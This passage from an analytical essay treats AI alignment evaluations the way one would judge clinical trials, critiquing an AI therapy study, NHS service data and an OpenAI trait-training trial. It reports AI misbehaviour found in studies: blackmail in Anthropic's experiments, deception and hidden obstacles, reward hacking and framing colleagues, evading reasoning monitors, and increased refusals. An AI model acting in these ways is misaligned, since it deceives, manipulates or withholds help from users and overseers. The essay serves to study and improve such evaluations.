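| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 31% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0% | 0.71 |

The exposure scores are averages over the 175 scenes classed as close to a crisis. Three of the four models would have received perfect scores in an evaluation of warmth alone.

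Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, but they had no copy of any model without it. The four models also differ in size, maker and much else, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of safety training, just as a therapy study with no control group can't isolate the effect of the therapy. The results from the two halves of the experiment also conflict more than the paper acknowledges. Sonnet did best in the exposure scenes and added by far the most safety messages in the CBT exercises, while Qwen and Gemini did the reverse. Some of the safety messages may also have been appropriate, since a careful therapist would probably not ignore a client who mentions self-harm.

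The scores are also uncertain. No clinician checked them, and the judges often disagreed about whether an answer suited the therapy (κ = 0.27). On this question, the strictest judge gave an average score of 0.52 and the most lenient gave 0.90. The paper's most dramatic claim, that performance collapses when the client is at imminent risk, rests on six scenes, and its tables give two different scores for Sonnet in those scenes, 0.72 and 0.33. The examples still convincingly show that some models misread the exercise. It is unclear whether safety training caused this, but a developer could find out by running the same scenes on versions of a model saved before and after that training.

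### What a harm report should contain

In the earlier example, the developer's model went from correcting 200 of 500 errors to correcting 350. It may have corrected 150 new errors and kept correcting the original 200, or it may have corrected 180 new ones and missed 30 that it used to correct. If those 30 were all about drug doses, the average would hide a serious problem. Unlike a therapist, the developer can check for this by giving the same message many times to the copies with and without fine-tuning, and seeing which messages the fine-tuned copy handles worse.

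Her report on harm should give at least the following:

- The number of messages on which the trained copy does reliably worse than the untouched one, and what those messages have in common.
- The effect of the same training data on a clean model, if the intervention is meant to repair a damaged one.
- Results with the default instructions, with none, and with cues from the training data.
- Results on practical tasks as well as questions about values, including tasks where the new behaviour would be a mistake.
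- Separate counts of rare, severe failures, with the number of attempts, so that a reader can tell whether "none found" means none in 50 or none in 50,000.
- How she looked for harm, who judged it and how well the judges agreed.

Some of this is already normal practice. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 disclosed that the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work. Developers are probably most likely to skip the comparison with a clean model, because they don't expect good data to do harm.

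### From trials to ordinary services

Efficacy is how well a treatment works in a trial, with selected patients, trained therapists and a fixed number of sessions. Effectiveness is how well it works in an ordinary service, where patients have several problems at once and therapists have less time. Treatment there is often shorter. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack* reports that patients in Better Access, Australia's national programme, had 5.4 sessions on average in 2021, fewer than in most trials of CBT. In *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy for Internalising Symptoms in Children and Adolescents*, a review of treatment in routine settings, 54% of depressed young people recovered with therapy and 48% without, by their own reports. Those figures come from only four studies with 181 participants, so they are compatible with a substantial benefit or none.

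England has the most complete records. NHS Talking Therapies, a free national service for anxiety and depression, collects questionnaires at every session, so it has a final score even for most patients who stop coming without warning. Patients count as ill at the start if they score at least 10 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire or at least 8 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire (other anxiety scales apply to some disorders). They count as recovered if they score below both thresholds at the end. A stricter published figure, reliable recovery, also requires a reliable change.

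In the year to March 2023, the service received about 1.76 million referrals. About 1.22 million led to a first treatment session, and about 670,000 to a completed course, which means two or more sessions. Of the patients who completed a course, about two-thirds reliably improved, and about half of those who had been ill at the start recovered.

The recovery rate leaves out everyone who came only once. Half of 670,000 is 335,000, so at most about 27% of those who started treatment are recorded as recovered. Some of the rest needed only a single session of advice, and others were still in treatment when the year ended, so the true share is higher, but nobody knows by how much. The service also has no untreated group, so its figures include natural recovery and regression to the mean. The 50% rate is useful for comparing years or clinics, provided they treat similar patients, but it doesn't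 measure what the therapy achieved.

### Do randomized trials suit therapy?

Sahanika Ratnayake, a philosopher of psychiatry at the University of Manchester, argues in a June 2026 editorial that trials have too much influence over which therapies such services offer (summarized in Stafford, 2026, *Therapy may be judged by the wrong standards, argues new analysis*). A trial needs a treatment that is much the same for everyone, aims at a particular disorder, fits within a set time and produces results that researchers can measure. Drugs meet these conditions easily, but therapists mix methods, follow the client's concerns and may work without an end date. A client may also understand himself better while his symptom score hardly changes.

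Researchers have responded by testing short therapies that follow manuals. Ratnayake compares this to testing one drug and having pharmacies dispense another. Public services then favour the therapies with the most trials, above all CBT. Only 11% of the more highly trained practitioners in NHS Talking Therapies offered anything else. She wants records from ordinary services, research on how therapy works, and patients' own accounts to be given authority alongside trials.

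Some evidence supports her view of time limits. *Effectiveness of Open-Ended Psychotherapy Under Clinically Representative Conditions* found that only 1% to 3% of patients deteriorated when therapy had no fixed end, perhaps because therapists could continue until a crisis had passed. But the rate is based on scores predicted from each patient's trend, which may hide late setbacks.

Lilienfeld and colleagues answered similar complaints eight years earlier. They accept that many trials measure only symptoms and exclude patients with more than one disorder, but regard these as faults of particular trials, which researchers can fix by measuring daily life and admitting a wider range of patients. They also point out that a result can't generalize to ordinary practice unless it is real. Observational studies share most of the weaknesses of trials, such as poor blinding, and lack their protection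 against regression to the mean and natural recovery. They consider it a fallacy to reject trials for being imperfect when the alternatives are worse.

They are more convincing on whether a therapy works at all. Clinical experience supported debriefing, and routine records without a comparison group might well have supported it too. Ratnayake is more convincing on which therapies get tested. Researchers can randomly assign patients to long, flexible therapy, and some have run trials that lasted 18 months or more. But such trials take so much time and money that evidence on short therapies will always accumulate faster, and long therapies that haven't been tested then look as if they had failed.

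### Failure rates in tests and in real use

A developer has less reason to worry about the pharmacy problem, because she can release exactly the weights she tested. What changes is everything around them, including the instructions, the tools and the people. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on two quantities:

failures per task = how often a risky situation arises × how often the model fails in it

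Most alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in ordinary use. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, while Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use. The situation may almost never arise there, but a company could also fail to notice a case.

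Improvements can also be smaller outside the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested models by asking about images it had removed. The older model o3 confidently described the missing images 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, a 90% reduction. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of GPT-5's, a 56% reduction. That October, OpenAI published similar figures for an update to GPT-5, counting answers that did not fully comply with its guidelines as failures.

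| Subject of the conversation | Failures in tests, before and after | Cut in tests | Estimated cut in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, the update looked better in testing than in real use. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, so the model had more room to improve on them. The estimates for real use are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

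The main difficulty in monitoring a released model is that seriously harmful conversations are rare. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that, of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of such conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag about 690 real cases and 10,000 false ones, so people would have to check the flagged conversations before reporting a rate. Users' ratings can't replace these checks, because Anthropic found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

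The monitor will miss some failures, because a user who gets a bad answer may just leave, like a patient who comes to one session and isn't counted. OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks avoid some of these problems by bringing realistic work into the test. Our developer could do something similar by replaying real conversations, with the users' permission, through both the trained and the untouched copy. But a replay can't show how users would have reacted to a different answer. To find out, she could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of her users for a month and compare the two groups, including the users who left.

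## A published alignment trial judged step by step

In June 2026, OpenAI published a trial in enough detail to judge each step. Research on emergent misalignment had already found that a narrow kind of bad behaviour can spread through much of what a model does. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour can spread too.

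### What the trial did and found

The team chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction or shutdown). A language model wrote conversations that each tested a trait in one of twelve fields, such as medicine, law or creative writing. For example, a truthful model might have to correct an unsupported claim in a medical conversation. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

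The researchers used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For one model, 95% of the training data was OpenAI's standard mix and 5% was conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing the traits. The baseline model started from the same point and got the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mix.

On new trait conversations, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The team also ran 53 independently constructed evaluations, which covered deception, cheating and health advice, among other topics. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average lead across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant.

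Two more models were used to test how far the effect spreads. One had only health conversations in its 5%, yet it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average lead of 11.3 points. The other had no health or science conversations and still improved on health evaluations.

### The comparison

The main baseline resembles a good usual-care arm. It rules out the possibility that the trait-trained model improved only because it had more reinforcement learning. This is a real concern. OpenAI's March 2026 experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, trained models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and their scores still rose on six of seven alignment evaluations in chat.

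The trial had no arm for a rival method. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* pointed out that nobody had directly compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, which relies on a written set of principles. The trial therefore can't show which of the two a developer should use.

### Independent runs

The paper does not report repeating any training run, and its error bars reflect only variation among the sampled answers. The p-values therefore apply to these particular models, not to the training method.

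Other experiments found different amounts of variation between repeated training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026), the one most like OpenAI's, compared two rewards using three seeds each. With one of the rewards, the measured effect was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and runs differed from each other by more than the two rewards did. But in *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs of a larger model scored between 46.8% and 48.8%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used a different kind of training and also found that repeated runs varied little compared with effects of 30 to 60 points.

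Averages over many evaluations may be steadier than single scores. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained the same model twice with different seeds. On a test of whether it would frame a colleague, one copy misbehaved 65% of the time and the other 39%. Their overall misalignment rates were much closer, at 12.8% and 10.0%. So OpenAI's average lead of 9.1 points is less likely to be due to luck than any single gain or loss among the 53.

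The trial also contains some accidental replication. All three models trained with trait rewards beat the baseline, while a fourth, trained on the same conversations with a different reward, scored about the same as the baseline. If luck alone decided the order, the three models trained with trait rewards would rank above the other two one time in ten, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

The trait-trained model beat the baseline by 7.1 points on a software engineering test and by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that the training did not reduce the model's abilities, but it should also make readers more cautious. It would be surprising if replacing 5% of the data with conversations about fairness and caution made a model that much better at fixing software. Careful habits may help with programming, or the baseline run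 may have been weak by chance, in which case part of the 9.1-point lead is luck as well. Repeating the baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

### Fifty-three outcomes

The team did not name a primary outcome, and the set of evaluations changes from one claim to the next. The team used 53 for the main result, 19 for the health-only model, ten for the test of a different reward and five for resistance to harmful fine-tuning. It calls the ten "representative" but doesn't explain how it chose them. It may have used smaller sets simply because evaluations are expensive to run, but readers can't check whether that was the reason.

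It is also unclear what an average over the 53 means. Before the trial, the team scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and measured how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. When the scores were randomly shuffled, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the evaluations do have something in common. Some of it is general ability, because adjusting for that lowered the average to 0.063. The team reasonably concludes that alignment evaluations partly reflect shared tendencies in a model, but the shared part is small. Even two tests of cheating, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly.

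Because the evaluations are only weakly correlated, a model that improves on many of them has probably learned more than how to pass one test, but an average of such different outcomes is hard to interpret. The count of 44 out of 53 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the results come from the same two models and one lucky run could shift many of them together. If the results were independent coin tosses, the chance of 44 or more wins would be below one in a million. Using 0.107 as the correlation in the design effect, however, the 53 evaluations count as 53 ÷ (1 + 52 × 0.107), or about eight independent ones. This estimate is rough, because retrained copies of one model may vary together more or less than different models do.

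Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average lead across the 16 was only 3.6 points, so its lead on the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The team accepts that evaluation awareness could be contributing to this gap. The artificial tests may also have left more room for improvement. Either way, 3.6 points is the better estimate of the improvement users would notice.

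### The active ingredient

The best-designed part of the trial is the arm with a different reward. The team used the same conversations but rewarded a model for being generally helpful and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations, whereas the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven, so seeing conversations about difficult choices was evidently not enough to produce those gains.

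OpenAI's experiment in March shows why the trial needed the arm. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained one model on stories about AI systems behaving well and another on stories about AI systems behaving badly. The two models ended up with similar scores on most of the chat evaluations, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. The fact that the stories were about AI may have mattered more than how the AI systems in them behaved.

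The helpfulness reward is still an imperfect placebo. Each trait conversation had its own marking criteria, and the paper doesn't say whether the helpfulness reward was equally specific. If it was vaguer, detailed marking of any kind might explain some of the gains. The trial also can't show which of the fifteen traits mattered, because the team trained them all together.

### OpenAI testing its own method

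All eight authors work at OpenAI, which also built many of the evaluations, so a reviewer would give the new method the highest allegiance score. The trial has some protection against this bias because it includes tests built by outside researchers, such as DeceptionBench and MASK, and because the team reported several results unfavorable to its method. OpenAI also published the mostly negative findings from its March experiment, although outsiders had invented the method tested there.

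Allegiance is easier to see in the team's summary of the trial. At the top of their blog post about the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the gains "persist under adversarial pressure". Much further down, they explain that the baseline in the fine-tuning test had received no reinforcement learning, and they call the result preliminary. The Decoder reported that harmful fine-tuning eroded the trained traits less, but left out the caveat.

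### Follow-up

In the first of two persistence tests, the team told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to be a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training had not made the trait-trained model resist instructions in general. This comparison used the proper baseline, but it covered only health and only changes to the prompt.

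Second, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the trait-trained model | Fall in the model from before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| HealthBench | 0.31 | 0.35 |
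| HealthBench Professional | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Both models learned much of the bad medical advice, but it spread less to other behaviour in the trait-trained model. The comparison is flawed because the baseline model had no reinforcement learning, while the trait-trained model had the full course, 95% of which had nothing to do with the traits. It is like comparing patients who had medication and a new therapy with patients who had neither, then crediting the therapy for the difference. The paper partly concedes this, saying that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench good behaviour whatever the data. The team already had the right baseline and could have fine-tuned it on the same bad advice without any new reinforcement learning.

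The trial also had no follow-up in the ordinary sense. The team included the trait conversations in the training mix and tested the model at the end of that training. They didn't continue training on standard data alone to see whether the gains faded, so the main results are like scores from patients who are still in therapy.

### Harms

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% across the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversations. The everyday difference would mean 12,000 extra refusals per million conversations. Many refusals in the alignment evaluations may have been right, since those tests often include harmful requests, but the paper doesn't report how many were.

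Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals explained the gains by looking only at cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the evaluations measure the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.061. On four of those, which cover scheming, compliance with OpenAI's rules and two kinds of deception, it was below 0.02. Refusals can't explain the whole improvement, but they could explain much of it on some of the tests that matter most for alignment.

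The paper doesn't name the three evaluations on which the model got significantly worse. A small loss on a minor test would matter little, but more dangerous advice in a crisis could outweigh many of the gains. The team did check whether training had taught the model to hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads its reasoning. In three tests, the monitor did slightly or substantially better on the trait-trained model than on the baseline.

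### A redesigned trial

A stronger version would keep the 5% design and use four arms, all starting from the same model and using the same amount of computation.

| Arm | What fills the 5% share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary training data | Shows what current training achieves |
| Trait reward | Trait conversations, marked for the traits | The method under test |
| Placebo reward | The same conversations, marked just as closely for clarity and layout | Separates good conduct from detailed marking |
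| Rival method | Training based on written principles | Shows whether the new method is worth choosing |

The number of runs needed depends on how much repeated runs vary, which nobody has reported for this set-up, but each arm needs at least four. *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health*, a guide to trials that assign whole communities, says that a trial with fewer than four clusters per arm has no chance of a low p-value. This is because with three runs per arm, every run in one arm would rank above every run in the other by chance 10% of the time. With four, that falls to about 3%.

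Above that minimum, the usual formula for 80% power gives these numbers:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect 9.1 points | Runs per arm to detect 3.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 (the minimum) | 4 (the minimum) |
| 2 points | 4 (the minimum) | 5 |
| 5 points | 5 | About 30 |

When the formula calls for only a handful of runs, its answer is slightly too low, so it would be wise to add one or two. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) found a standard deviation of about 5 points in his own experiments, but the average of many evaluations should vary less. OpenAI could estimate the variation in its own trial by first training the standard arm four times. It would need to measure the primary outcome itself, because some outcomes vary much less than others. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek model,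 its accuracy varied, but it reasoned entirely in Greek every time.

The primary outcome should be the average score on the 16 evaluations built from real use, because those are closest to what the method is for. Before training begins, the team would publish that choice, the full list of other evaluations and a promise to run all of them on every arm. It would also set a limit on harm, such as a maximum rise of half a percentage point in refusals in everyday conversations, which the published model would have exceeded.

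People outside the team should do some of the scoring. Conversations from real users can't easily leave OpenAI, so blinded outside raters could work there, checking a sample of the judge model's scores and deciding which refusals were reasonable. OpenAI could also release the trait conversations and marking criteria so that others could try the method on open models. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, had to repeat an Anthropic experiment without Anthropic's models or training environments. Their models learned to cheat, as Anthropic's had, but did not become consistently misaligned, and the set-ups differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

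The team would then test the models in every arm at the end of training and again after an equal amount of reinforcement learning on standard data alone. It would also fine-tune copies from each arm on harmless data and on bad medical advice, and test them after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

The full design needs 24 reinforcement learning runs, six per arm, whereas the published trial used five. Many researchers are reluctant to make much smaller increases. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mostly relies on one model per result because retraining costs far more than further testing, although it repeats the last stage of training several times in one setting. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data without repeating them across seeds, also because of the cost. Training half as many combinations with two seeds each would have taken the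 same number of runs and given some idea of how much the results vary by seed.

OpenAI could start with the improvements that need no new reinforcement learning. It could fine-tune the existing baseline on the bad medical advice, name the three evaluations that got worse, and have people judge the extra refusals. The next priority would be four new runs each of the standard and trait-reward arms. These eight runs, three more than the published trial used, would be the first real test of whether the method works when repeated. The placebo and rival arms could begin on a smaller model and move to full size only if the main effect replicates.
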